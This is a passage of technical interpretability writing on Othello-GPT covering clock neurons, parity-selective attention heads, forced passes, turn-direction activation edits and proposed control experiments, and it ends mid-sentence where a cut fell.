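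A neuron in a later layer may receive the position signal through several other neurons, so the direct contribution of the original position vector can be small even if the neuron depends on it. Researchers can instead change the position embedding while keeping the moves the same. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.2 after 20 moves and 0.9 after 40. The researcher gives the model a list of 20 moves but replaces the position vector for move 20 with the one for move 40. The activation should rise to about 0.9 if the neuron follows the position embedding and stay near 0.2 if it follows the number of discs.

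The shift should be by an even number of places. An odd shift would also reverse the parity signal, which could swap "mine" and "theirs" across the board and affect the neuron for a reason other than move number. An even shift still creates inputs that did not occur in training, such as a board with 24 discs paired with the position vector for move 40. Attention heads that use position to find earlier moves may also fail. The researcher can reduce this problem by changing only the position term in a first-layer neuron's input and leaving attention as it was.

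The opposite test keeps the position in the sequence the same and changes the number of discs. If a list of 20 moves includes one square twice, it has 20 positions but only 19 different squares. A neuron that counts discs should then respond as it normally does after 19 moves, although the model may also react to the repetition itself, since no legal game contains one. One repetition changes the disc count only slightly, so several would make the test more sensitive, but they would also take the model further from its training data.

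If the position test changes the neuron's activation and the disc test does not, the neuron very probably follows position. A neuron could also combine both sources, and each test would then have a partial effect. This is quite plausible, since both sources give the same move number in every training game and nothing in training favours one over the other.

### Whether board rules explain these neurons

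Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to Othello-GPT's neurons. In layer 5, the trees explained 70% of the variance or less for 1,135 neurons. Singh and colleagues suggest that these neurons probably take part in computations that are more distributed or do not follow rules. Some could be clocks, but the study did not look for them.

The trees could use 320 facts about each position, none of which was the move number. A tree can still estimate the move number by checking whether squares are empty, but these trees had a maximum depth of four, so they could check at most four facts about any position.

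If squares filled in random order, such a tree could estimate the move number only from how many of the four squares were full. For a neuron whose activation rises steadily with the move number, the best such estimate would explain about 67% of the variance, just below the study's 70% cut-off. In real games, a tree could do better by choosing squares that tend to fill at particular times. Some neurons that follow the move number may therefore be among those that board rules appear to explain, and others could be among the 1,135.

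Singh and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to each neuron, with a penalty that favours using few inputs, and found that it generally did worse than the trees. If the penalty is weak enough, though, the regression should do better than the tree for a neuron whose activation rises steadily with n, because adding up the empty squares gives n exactly. Neurons for which the regression clearly does better are therefore good candidates for clocks or disc counters.

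The study's replacement experiment doesn't settle whether the model needs clocks either. Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy fell sharply when they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activation. But the less well-explained neurons kept working normally throughout, so the model could still use any clocks among them. Singh and colleagues say their method could be extended to include features that link different points in time.

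### Time features in sparse autoencoders

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features that involve many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training penalises it for active features, and a feature that tracked the move number by rising throughout the game would incur that penalty at nearly every position. The autoencoder may instead learn features for short periods, such as the endgame, or spread information about the move number across features for individual squares.

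*How GPT learns layer by layer* used sparse autoencoders to look for features of disc colour and "stability" in Othello-GPT. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it, as with any disc in a corner. The paper reports no time features, but it scored features only on how well they predicted the state of particular squares, which would not have shown that a feature tracked time.

Some of its stability features may follow the stage of the game rather than stability. The paper scores them by AUROC, the probability that a feature is more active in a random position where a given square is stable than in a random position where it is not. Chance is 0.5, and the paper focuses on scores above 0.8. A stable disc stays stable, so stability becomes more common as the game goes on. If a square is equally likely to become stable at any point in the game, a feature that only rises with the move number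 has an AUROC of about 0.83. If the square always becomes stable in the second half, the AUROC is about 0.94.

Feature 349 in layer 4 fits this explanation. It scores above 0.8 for 26 squares, and the highest-scoring squares, at 0.83 to 0.85, lie along all four edges of the board. A clock or a general disc count would predict stability about equally well on opposite sides of the board, but a feature that responds to discs in one area should not.

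Feature 917 in layer 2, by contrast, seems to respond to what is happening around one corner. It scores 0.95 for that corner and progressively less for squares further along the adjoining edge. The paper notes that the features vary between training runs and may reflect edge or corner configurations rather than stability. Calculating AUROC separately at each move number would test whether time explains the scores. A feature that tracks only the move number would fall to 0.5, while one that responds to stable discs should still score well above that.

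*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) reports clearer candidates for time features. Zhang trained a six-layer model on 6×6 Othello and used sparse autoencoders and transcoders to find features in it. Transcoders use a sparse dictionary to imitate a feed-forward layer. Zhang then fitted decision trees to describe when each feature was active, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game.

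One transcoder feature in layer 1 is active when the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. Zhang calls it an endgame detector. This rule predicts when the feature is active with an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. In an example game, the feature's activation rose from 0.9 after 27 moves to 11.0 after the 32nd and last move.

On this board, 28 discs means that 24 moves have been played, so the first half of the rule could describe a feature that tracks either the disc count or the move number. Zhang's list of facts included the number of discs and whether the game was in its early, middle or late phase, but not the exact move number. A tree could therefore describe a feature that tracks the move number as one that counts discs, without losing accuracy. The second half of the rule suggests that the feature also responds to how few moves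 are available, though available moves tend to be few near the end of the game.

A feature in layer 2 is active only after the last move of the example game. Its rule requires all four corners and three of the edges to be full, which again could describe the board or the time in the game. Zhang found 29 duplicates of this feature.

Other features respond to whether a particular square has appeared in the move list. One autoencoder feature stays active for 26 moves of the example game and switches off when someone plays on its square. This happens at a different time in each game, although in the example game alone the feature seems to separate early moves from late ones. By the calculation for a single square, the move number would explain about a third of the feature's variance.

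Judging from Zhang's model, a transformer can probably learn at least an approximate signal for the stage of the game without position embeddings. The model uses rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens and adds no position vector to the input. Its endgame detector must therefore get its information from the board, the discs already played, or attention that uses distances within the list, such as the distance from the marker that opens each game.

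The same model's vocabulary includes a token for a pass, which adds an entry to the list but no disc to the board. Comparing positions with the same number of discs but different numbers of passes would therefore show whether a feature follows place in the list or the number of discs, without using illegal lists. The difference is small, however, and positions after a pass may differ in other ways.

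Zhang tested six interventions on features for moves, board squares, move history and combinations of these. None involved the endgame detector, so it is unclear whether the model uses it to predict moves.

### Positional neurons in language models

Language models also have neurons whose activity depends on position. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found some while looking for neurons that never activate. These neurons activated only at the first few positions of a text, whatever kind of text it was. This led to a wider search for such neurons.

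The search used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether a neuron is active. If f_pos is how often the neuron is active at a given position, f is how often it is active overall and there are T equally common positions, the mutual information is

I = (1/T) × Σ [f_pos × log(f_pos / f) + (1 − f_pos) × log((1 − f_pos) / (1 − f))]

where the sum runs over all positions. A neuron that is equally active everywhere has I = 0. One that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second has I = 0.69 with natural logarithms.

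The paper counts a neuron as positional if I is above 0.05, a fairly low threshold. A neuron active 66% of the time in one half of the text and 34% in the other would pass. If that neuron is either on or off, position explains only about 10% of its variance, far less than the 50% that would fit the 2024 group's description of clock neurons. Counts of "positional" and "clock" neurons are therefore not comparable unless researchers apply the same measure to both.

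Mutual information is also less convenient for Othello-GPT because its neurons use GELU, a smooth activation function, and have no exact "off" state. The researcher has to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as on. Singh and colleagues used 10% of the neuron's maximum activation for one version of their trees. The share of variance needs no threshold, though a few extreme activations can dominate it.

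Position is easier to separate from content in language than in Othello. The 100th token of a text could be almost any word in almost any context, so a neuron that activates in the same range of positions across different kinds of text is probably responding to position. *Neurons in Large Language Models* makes this argument but adds that such a neuron is responsible for position only "to a certain extent". The same argument doesn't work for Othello-GPT, because every game has the same number of discs on the board at a given move number.

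## Attention heads that pick out every other move

A neuron works on one position in the move list at a time, so it gets information about earlier moves only through attention. At each position, an attention head gives that position and all earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then adds information from them to the residual stream in proportion to those weights. Some heads in Othello-GPT's first layer give nearly all their weight to moves an odd number of steps back, and others to moves an even number of steps back. As long as nobody has passed, this separates one player's moves from the other's.

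### Which heads do it

In 2023, Nanda noticed that some heads attended only to moves with the same parity as the current one. He later called this the first hint of the own/opponent encoding, which was missed at the time. Nanda and colleagues then identified two groups of heads in the first layer. Heads 4 and 7 attend only to moves the researchers call "MY", and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend only to those they call "YOURS".

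*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the 2024 working note, describes the same layer by distance. It numbers layers and heads from zero, so head 0.2 is the third head of the first layer. Adding one to its head numbers gives exactly the two groups in the paper:

| Distance of the moves attended to | Who made those moves, without passes | Heads counted from 0 (note) | Heads counted from 1 (paper) |
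|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (1, 3, 5, ...) | The player about to move | 0.0, 0.2, 0.7 | 1, 3, 8 |
| Even (2, 4, 6, ...) | The player who has just moved | 0.3, 0.6 | 4, 7 |

The note's closing summary lists head 0.5 where its text has 0.6. This is almost certainly a slip, since the paper puts head 6 in neither group. The match also suggests that the paper's "MY" heads follow the player who has just moved, although its board labels use MINE for the player about to move. Describing the heads by distance avoids this confusion.

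Of the five heads, head 0.2 gives most of its weight to the move one step back and head 0.3 to the move two steps back. Heads 0.0, 0.7 and 0.6 have similar striped patterns, but their weights do not fade in the same way with distance.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports the same split in the first layer of an 8-layer model: three heads for odd distances, two for even distances and three that fit neither. This may not be independent confirmation. The paper says its authors trained the model, but it also thanks Li and Nanda for releasing theirs. Its two example heads from the first layer also have the same numbers and roles as heads 0.0 and 0.3. The order of heads is arbitrary in separately trained networks, so this match suggests that the weights may be the same.

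By the paper's rough classification, at least three quarters of the heads in the second to sixth layers are parity-selective, compared with under 30% in the last two. In later layers, these heads attend mostly to the nearest moves of the relevant parity. Parity-selective heads also appear in a one-layer model, so they do not depend on a deep network first computing the board state.

### How position embeddings could produce the pattern

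A head's weights come from scores. For the current position t and a position s no later than t, the score is

score(t, s) = (x_t W_Q) · (x_s W_K) / 8

where x_t and x_s are the vectors entering the layer, and W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training. The 8 is the square root of 64, the number of dimensions in each head. The softmax function then makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score.

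In the first layer, x_t is a token vector plus a position vector, leaving aside normalisation. Suppose each position vector contains a fixed vector u whose sign changes with every move, so that

p_t = (−1)^t u + r_t

where r_t is everything else. Multiplying the alternating parts at t and s gives one term of the score:

c × (−1)^(t−s), with c = (u W_Q) · (u W_K) / 8

The term depends only on whether the distance t − s is odd or even. If c = −3, it adds 3 to the score at odd distances and subtracts 3 at even distances. This difference of 6 gives a move at an odd distance about 400 (e^6) times the weight of one at an even distance. At the 30th position, the 15 moves at odd distances would together get 99.75% of the weight, or about 6.7% each. If c = +3, even distances would get the larger weight instead, so both kinds of head can use the same alternating component.

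This term alone does not fully explain the observed patterns, because it gives equal weight to moves one, three and five steps back, whereas head 0.2 favours the nearest. A second term that grows with s would produce that preference. If the score rises by 1 for each position nearer the end of the list, then with c = −3 the move one step back receives about 86% of the total weight.

The even-distance heads need another term to lower the score for the current move. That move is at distance zero, which is even, so c = +3 alone would give it as much weight as the move two steps back. According to the note, the pattern of head 0.6 starts two steps back. The position vectors could supply this term too. If two of their components trace a circle as the position in the list increases, their contribution to the score depends only on distance and can peak at a chosen number of steps back.

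### Evidence for the mechanism

These formulas show that position embeddings could produce the heads' patterns, but not that the trained weights work this way. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* provides some evidence that they do. It found that attention patterns hardly change from game to game, with the attention weights having an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games. Only the token vectors differ between games, so a fixed pattern in the first layer must come mostly from position.

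The variance is small, but not negligible. If a head at the 30th position gave all its weight to one move, and that move was equally likely to be any of the 30, the variance would be 1/30 × 29/30, or about 0.032. The reported figure is about 2% of that. But its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.026, more than a third of the 0.067 that each move receives when 15 share the weight equally. The choice of moves may therefore adjust the weights within a mostly fixed pattern. The figure is also an average over heads throughout the network, so it doesn't show what happens in the first layer.

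The closest thing to a direct check comes from a different model, a 6-layer Othello transformer with 128 dimensions. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained this model and used sparse dictionaries to split its activations into features. Because an attention score is a product of two vectors, they could divide it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

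He and colleagues applied this to a second-layer head that attends to the opponent's moves and examined its attention score from token 14 to token 13. The largest contributors at both tokens were the position embeddings and first-layer features that indicated which colour had made the move. They concluded that the two together produce the alternating pattern.

This supports the idea that position embeddings help to sort the moves, but it leaves the formula largely untested. A softmax depends on differences between scores, and breaking down the score for token 13 alone cannot explain why that token scores higher than token 12. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain the relative strength of scores. The head is also in the second layer, where the colour features might derive from the position embeddings.

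A researcher could test this explanation on the first layer of Othello-GPT with a few lines of code and no games. For each head, they would use W_Q and W_K to score every pair of position vectors and arrange the scores in a 59 × 59 table. If the explanation is right, the tables for the five parity-selective heads should show a chequerboard pattern.

An estimate of u would make the test more precise. As an exercise for other researchers, Nanda suggested subtracting the average odd position embedding from the average even one to get an "I am playing white" direction. Half of that difference estimates u, and the formula then gives c for each head. c should be clearly negative for heads 0.0, 0.2 and 0.7, clearly positive for 0.3 and 0.6, and probably closer to zero for the other three.

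### Following a move through the heads

In the working note's example, B3 is the 30th move. At the 31st position, head 0.2 attends mostly to the previous position, and its remaining matrices turn the B3 token into a vector that points away from "B3 is blank". At the 32nd position, B3 is two positions back, and head 0.3 provides the same information. After that, heads 0.0 and 0.7 can provide it when B3 is an odd number of positions back, and head 0.6 can when the number is even.

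The note traced the one-back and two-back steps in detail and found the same behaviour in other games (20 for head 0.2). For longer distances, it relies on how the attention patterns look and leaves verification to future work. It also found that all eight heads in the layer can convert a token into a "not blank" signal for its square, so the parity-selective heads differ mainly in which positions they collect this signal from.

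Nanda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the weights. They multiplied each token vector by a head's matrices and compared the result with the probe's direction for "empty" on that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. In 4,569 partial games that included a move on A4, they also replaced that move with another that kept the game legal, and measured how each first-layer head's output changed along the "A4 is empty" direction. They separated the results by who had played on A4, because different heads carry the two players' moves.

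Separating odd-distance moves from even-distance moves is more useful for working out who owns each disc than for finding empty squares. If the odd-distance heads write their moves as "mine" and the even-distance heads write their moves as "theirs", the first layer already records who placed each disc, which is the information behind Garg's 80% floor for the board. Finding empty squares does not require the separation, since one head that spread its weight over the whole list could collect the information needed for that.

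An example from the 6-layer model suggests how the next steps could work. He and colleagues traced a second-layer feature for a captured disc back to three first-layer features for moves 6, 7 and 8, which lay on one line. The attention heads had marked these moves as white, black and white, and the feed-forward step combined this information to represent the middle disc as having turned white.

In the third layer of the same model, heads copied parts of the board from one position to another. White had just made move 8. One head copied the information that a disc belonged to white from move 6, which was also white's, so the label could stay the same. A different head copied three black discs from move 7. They belonged to the player who had just moved at move 7 but to the opponent at move 8, so their label had to change. In general, for a disc that keeps its colour,

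label at t = (−1)^(t−s) × label at s

where +1 stands for one player's discs and −1 for the other's. A head restricted to even distances can copy labels unchanged, and one restricted to odd distances can reverse them all. A head that mixed the two would partly cancel its own signal.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* hypothesises that such heads play the same role in the 8-layer model. He and colleagues' example makes this plausible, but they analysed only one randomly chosen input this way. The three largest contributions also made up only a small part of the feature's activation, though most of the rest came from features with similar meanings.

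### What a forced pass does

The sorting goes wrong after a pass, because distance no longer reveals who made a move. Suppose again that white has to pass after move 51, so that black also makes move 52. White then makes move 53 and black makes move 54. At position 54, a head that relies on parity treats every move at an odd distance as white's and every move at an even distance as black's:

| Move | Distance from move 54 | Player according to distance | Actual player |
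|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | White | White |
| 52 | 2 | Black | Black |
| 51 | 3 | White | Black |
| 50 | 4 | Black | White |
| 49 | 5 | White | Black |

All moves before the pass end up in the wrong group, while those after it are sorted correctly. Passes tend to come late, so most moves are usually in the wrong group. Even at position 59 in this example, only 7 of the 58 earlier moves would be in the right group. A second pass would put the oldest moves back in the right group and leave those between the two passes in the wrong one.

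Both kinds of head write that a square is no longer blank, so the record of empty squares should stay accurate, but the ownership labels would not. Reversing every label at position 54 would not fix them, because that would corrupt the information from moves 52 and 53.

A repair has to account for the number of passes between two moves. If k_s is the number of passes before move s, the sign (−1)^(s + k_s) indicates which player made that move. A head that used this sign instead of (−1)^s at both positions would sort all the moves by player correctly. Heads in the first layer cannot do this, because their position vectors are the same whether or not anyone has passed. The first layer's feed-forward step or a later layer would have to detect the pass and write a corrected turn signal at the positions after it. Later heads could then use that signal to select which moves to attend to, and copy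 the board across the pass with the right labels.

Attention patterns in games with a pass could show whether the model makes this correction. In the first layer, the stripes should continue unchanged after the pass. A later head that tracks which player actually moved would break the alternation at the pass, attending to both move 51 and move 52 when it collects black's moves.

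## Changing the turn signal and watching the predicted moves

A probe can find the turn in activations that have no effect on the model's predictions. The signal may be left over from the input, or the model may already have used it in an earlier layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* gives an example involving the board. The experiment changed one layer's activations to match the board after a different move, then compared the model's output with its normal output for that board. Averaged over 50 games, the change worked best in the middle layers and seemed to do nothing in the last two, although a linear probe there still classified 99.5% of squares correctly.

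A linear probe can also read the turn from a direction that a model's later layers do not use to choose the move. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe from a written description of the board. A linear probe identified whose turn it was without error, but shifting a middle layer's activations along the turn direction did not change the output. Random shifts of the same size disrupted it, so the turn shift was large enough to have an effect if later layers had used that direction.

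They also copied the whole residual vector at the answer position from one board to another. With copying at layer 25 of 28, the model predicted the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. At layers 13, 17 and 21, copying changed nothing. Later layers can still attend to the prompt, so the turn may affect the move by a route that neither experiment blocked.

### Editing and scoring the turn

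To switch the turn in Othello-GPT, the researcher adds a multiple of the probe direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αd

where d is the "black to play" direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the edit. Suppose x · d is about −3 when white is to move and +3 when black is. An edit with α = 6 then turns a typical white position into a typical black one. Individual positions vary, so the same edit will undershoot in some and overshoot in others. Reflecting each position's value about the midpoint between the two averages would avoid this.

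The board stays the same, so the correct predictions after the edit are the other player's legal moves. It helps to sort the squares by who could play on them:

| Who can legally play there | Probability before the edit | Probability after a successful switch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original player | High | Near zero |
| Both players | High | High |
| Only the other player | Near zero | High |
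| Neither player | Near zero | Near zero |

An edit that merely damages the model should also raise the values in the last row. Cao and colleagues classify a move to a square that only the other player can use as a turn violation. They found candidates for all three of their kinds of illegal move at 97.8% of positions, so nearly every position can be used for this test. They left testing whether changing the activations can make the model produce each kind to future work.

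Baldwin scores edits by how much probability the model gives to illegal moves. Nanda and colleagues take the model's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and count wrong inclusions and omissions. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the other player has eight legal moves and the model gives equal probability to those eight and two illegal ones. The probability measure gives an error of 0.2, but the count could be 0, 2 or 4, depending on which eight of the ten tied moves are ranked highest.

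### What happened when Baldwin switched the turn

Before any edit, Baldwin's model predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions. The probe's two turn directions were nearly opposite, so adding one was almost the same as subtracting the other.

In the main example, Baldwin switched the turn from white to black after layer 1. The model then gave high probability to almost exactly the right moves, but it gave two wrong moves the same probability. The board probes suggested that these errors arose as the model gradually rebuilt its picture of the board from the other player's point of view over the middle layers, assigning some discs to the wrong owner. In a second example, with a more complex position, Baldwin made the switch after layer 3, and the model still arrived at a fairly coherent board.

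The parity-selective attention heads could explain this delay. Suppose a head in a later layer selects which moves to attend to by comparing the turn signals at two positions, and the edit reverses the signal only at the latest one. A head that normally attends to even distances would then attend to odd distances. This head copies ownership labels unchanged, and the labels at odd distances are from the other player's point of view, as the switched turn requires. A head that normally attends to odd distances would attend to even distances and reverse the labels there, so both heads would write the inverted board.

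The first layer, however, has already recorded who placed each disc, and an edit after that layer doesn't change this record. The old and new labels would then conflict, which could produce the partly wrong board that Baldwin saw. Mistakes are likely on the disc just played, because it belongs to the opponent except immediately after a pass.

This explanation requires the edit to affect only the latest position. If Baldwin added the "black to play" vector at every position, all of them would look like black's turn, and the heads could no longer use the signal to tell the players' moves apart. Baldwin does not say which positions received the edit, so a replication should try both versions and check whether the attention patterns change as predicted.

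### Results across many positions

An appendix to Baldwin's report combines many turn switches. Without an edit, the error is about 0.7, which means that about 70% of the model's probability is on moves only the original player can make. Most of the rest is on squares either player could use.

Among the strengths and layers Baldwin tried, a strength of 2 in layer 1 gave the lowest average error. Later layers needed stronger edits. Baldwin's explanation is that the model has computed more of the board by then, so overturning that work is more unusual. Another, simpler reason may be that the residual vector tends to grow as each layer adds to it, which makes an edit of fixed size relatively smaller. Measuring each edit against the distance between the average black-to-move and white-to-move activations in that layer would help separate the two explanations.

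The layer-1 edits worked consistently later in the game but did particularly badly in the first several moves. One possible reason is that an edit after layer 1 comes too late in the opening. Nanda and colleagues found that in the first few moves, the model has sometimes worked out both the board and the legal moves correctly by the end of the first layer, perhaps because it has memorised common openings. Alternatively, the switched positions may be too unfamiliar. A position with the same number of discs but the other player to move can arise only after a pass, and players hardly ever have to pass in the opening. Making the edit at the input, before layer 1, would help to distinguish these explanations, because it should make the early switches work only if the original edit came too late.

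### A feature that was harder to change

Baldwin also tried to edit a feature that does not exist in ordinary Othello. The program that generated the training games gave players a preferred corner, choosing the legal move closest to that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A new model trained on 5 million of these games learned the preference and still predicted legal moves in 98.6% of positions from unbiased games.

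A probe for the preferred corner reached 99% accuracy in the middle layers. But a similar probe on the original model, which was not trained on biased games, reached 93%. Players who prefer a corner put more discs there, so the board largely shows which corner they prefer.

Changing this feature shifted the model's preference from the top left towards the bottom right, but no setting Baldwin tried fully reversed it. Baldwin had to add the direction at several layers, because the output returned to normal after a single edit. The best attempts moved the top prediction to the square nearest the bottom right, but the old favourite remained more likely than the other legal moves. In a position with ten legal moves, the game generator would play the favourite 82% of the time and each other move 2% of the time, so a complete switch should have reduced the old favourite to about 2%. Stronger edits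 made the model give similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not.

Unlike the turn edit, this edit immediately disturbed the board representation. Later layers then restored the true board, which may explain why edits made only in early layers had no visible effect. The comparison suggests that the turn direction overlaps less with the board representation, which is encouraging for the turn result. It also shows that a feature can be easy to read but hard to change without disturbing others.

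### How strong the evidence is

Judging by these examples, Othello-GPT probably uses something along the turn direction, because an edit that only damaged the model would be unlikely to make it predict nearly all of the other player's moves. But this is a student report that describes two turn switches in detail, and the strengths of the edits were tuned by hand. The appendix covers more positions but doesn't compare the turn direction with other directions, and the only error figure it gives is the baseline of 0.7.

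A lower average error could also mean that the edit erased the turn signal instead of switching it. Suppose each player has ten legal moves, and three of them are the same. Without an edit, seven of the original player's ten moves are illegal for the other player, so the baseline error is 0.7. If the signal is erased, the model might spread its probability evenly over the 17 squares that are legal for at least one player, and the error would fall to 7/17, or 0.41. A stronger study should therefore report the probability in each row of the table above, and choose the edit's strength on one set of games before testing it on another.

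A basic control is to make edits of the same length in random directions. Cao and colleagues note that random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.035, ignoring sign, so a random edit of strength 10 would move the turn signal by about 0.35. If random edits strengthen predictions of the other player's moves as much as the turn edit does, the effect is not specific to the turn direction.

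The random-direction control cannot rule out overlap between the turn direction d and the board directions, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with any particular group of discs. Overlap is a risk with probe directions. In one of Baldwin's board edits, changing the disc on A1 also changed B2 in the model's representation, and the model wrongly gave B4 a low probability. A researcher could remove the part of d that lies in the space spanned by the board probe's directions, then repeat the edit with what remains. The board probe needs at most two independent directions for each of the 64 squares, or 128 in all. A random direction would have about a quarter of its squared length in that space (128/512), so a much larger share for d would suggest that it carries board information.

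The test positions should also cover the whole game evenly, since the results depend so much on move number. Some should come after a pass, because those can show whether the direction carries the true turn or just parity. Suppose white is to move but parity would give black. If the signal follows the true turn, adding "black to play" should switch the predictions to black's moves. If it follows parity, it already indicates black, so adding "black to play" should do little and adding "white to play" should have the larger effect. Testing both edits at the same positions would distinguish the two cases, provided that the model predicts the right player's moves before the edit.

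Finally, a clean switch should not change which squares the model represents as empty, because that does not depend on whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. After a turn switch, this probe should give the same answers, while the own/opponent probe should eventually reverse its label for every disc. If the model starts to predict moves onto occupied squares, the edit has changed more than the turn.

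### Removing clock neurons

No published study appears to have tested move number in the same way, either by removing clock neurons or by shifting Othello-GPT's position embeddings and scoring its predicted moves. Both experiments would be fairly easy to run.

To remove the time information from a clock neuron, the researcher fixes its activation at its average over all moves. The direct effect on a square's score is

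change in score = (average activation − normal activation) × w

where w is the neuron's output weight for that square. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 0.2 early in the game and 0.9 late, with an average of 0.55, and that w = 2 for a corner. Fixing the neuron raises the corner's score by 0.7 early in the game and lowers it by 0.7 late. If clock neurons adjust the scores of edges and corners to the stage of the game, their removal should therefore have opposite effects at the two ends of the game and little effect in between.

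The share of top predictions that are legal could easily fail to show this. Raising a move's logit by 0.7 roughly doubles its odds, so an illegal corner move would go from a probability of 0.1% to about 0.2% and would still almost never be the top choice. A better test would measure the probabilities of edge and corner moves directly, and compare the result with the effect of removing other neurons from the same layer whose activations vary as much and whose output weights are about as large.

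If errors appear on all kinds of squares, the neurons probably do something more general, such as adjusting thresholds for other neurons. If nothing changes, the model may not use them, or it may get the same information elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that their board edits worked only when they changed enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain available or the model may repair its computation after an edit. Removing the clock neurons from all layers together would be a better test than removing them one at a time.

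### Shifting the position embeddings

Swapping position vectors, the test that separates clock neurons from disc counters, can also reveal how the model's predicted moves depend on position. The effect depends on the size of the shift and on whether it applies to the latest position or to the whole list:

| Shift | Parity signal | Distances between moves | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
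| Latest position, by one | Reversed at that position | Changed by one | Whether position sets the turn |
| Latest position, by two | Unchanged | Changed by two | Whether any change to that position causes errors |
| Whole list, by one | Reversed everywhere | Unchanged | Whether absolute parity matters |
| Whole list, by two | Unchanged | Unchanged | Whether the stage of the game matters |

If the model works out whose turn it is from the latest move's position in the list, shifting that position by one, but not by two, should move probability to the other player's legal moves. The one-step shift could work better than Baldwin's edit because it reverses the turn signal before the first layer has recorded who placed each disc. If both shifts cause similar errors, the model is probably reacting to a mismatched position vector.

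Shifting the whole list by one reveals more about how the model works out who owns each disc. If the model counts back from the latest move, the owners of the discs that players placed should mostly stay the same, because the distances between moves have not changed. The exceptions would be the four starting discs and any captures that depend on them. If the predictions switch to the other player's moves throughout, the model must rely more directly on an absolute signal for whether it is black's or white's turn.

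Shifting the whole list by two should have only a small effect, because the stage of the game barely changes. Larger even-numbered shifts would better test whether the model uses the stage. If a list of 20 moves receives the position vectors for moves 21 to 40, a model that gets the stage from its position embeddings should give more probability to edges and corners that are still illegal. No change would suggest that the model relies on the discs instead, or that it doesn't use the stage at all. If the probabilities rise, the researcher can repeat the shift while holding the clock neurons at their values from before the shift. If the rise then disappears, the clock neurons carry the position signal that affects the predictions for those squares.

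## When the model computes the turn, the board and the legal moves

A signal for the turn or the move number can affect a prediction only if the model computes it early enough to use. "Early" can refer to the layer at which information becomes readable or to the stage of the game. Across Othello-GPT's layers, turn parity becomes readable first, then the empty squares, then the owner of each disc, and usually the full set of legal moves last. Late in the game, however, the legal moves are sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board.

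### The order across layers

The position embeddings supply parity before the first layer, but the model must use attention to collect the earlier moves and compute which squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy at the input and 98.9% after the first layer's attention step.

The first figure is about what a probe could achieve from the move number and the latest move alone. If the 60 playable squares filled up in random order, a probe could label them all empty up to move 30 and occupied after that, while always labelling the latest move and the four centre squares as occupied. It would be right on about 77% of squares, averaged over the 59 input positions.

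The model takes longer to work out who owns each disc. The table combines three of Nanda and colleagues' measurements. For the last column, they applied the model's output matrix after every layer. This matrix normally converts the final vector into a score for each square.

| Layers completed | Squares correctly read as own, opponent or empty | F1 score for discs flipped by the latest move | Top prediction illegal |
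|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 0.75 | 21.5% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 0.86 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 0.92 | 11.2% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 0.95 | 7.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.96 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 0.97 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.96 | 0.1% |

The table assumes that the first probe results come from after the first layer, although their label suggests the input. Cao and colleagues' results provide some support for this, because their board probe also peaked after the seventh layer, at 99.48%, compared with 99.40% one layer earlier and 99.43% one layer later. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) retrained models of the same size on Othello and on variants with different rules, and again found that board probes were less accurate in earlier layers.

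The neurons that recognise capture patterns mostly appear in layers where the model has nearly finished computing the board. According to Singh and colleagues, the first five layers compute the board, the sixth and seventh compute the legal moves, and the eighth cleans up the output. Similarly, the group that described clock neurons found hardly any pattern neurons in the first three layers, as they report in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Switching off such neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching legal move by 1.5% on average, but switching them off in the eighth raised it by 15%. They suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities, because training on random games favours giving every legal move the same probability.

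These steps overlap. After one layer, the top prediction is legal 78.5% of the time, although the board probe still gets about six squares wrong. The model only has to rank one legal square first, and a rough rule can help, such as preferring empty squares next to a disc. Every legal move is on such a square, and in the intermediate layers, illegal squares that fit the rule tend to score higher than other illegal squares.

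*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports an experiment in which the last feed-forward step received only the first layer's output and the last layer's attention output. The share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, which is still very low. The layers in between are still necessary because the last attention step reads their output, but the model evidently does not directly need the scores they have built up in the residual stream. This complicates the idea that each layer simply adds to a growing set of scores.

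### Why the model cannot replay the game

A program that follows the rules updates the board once per move:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

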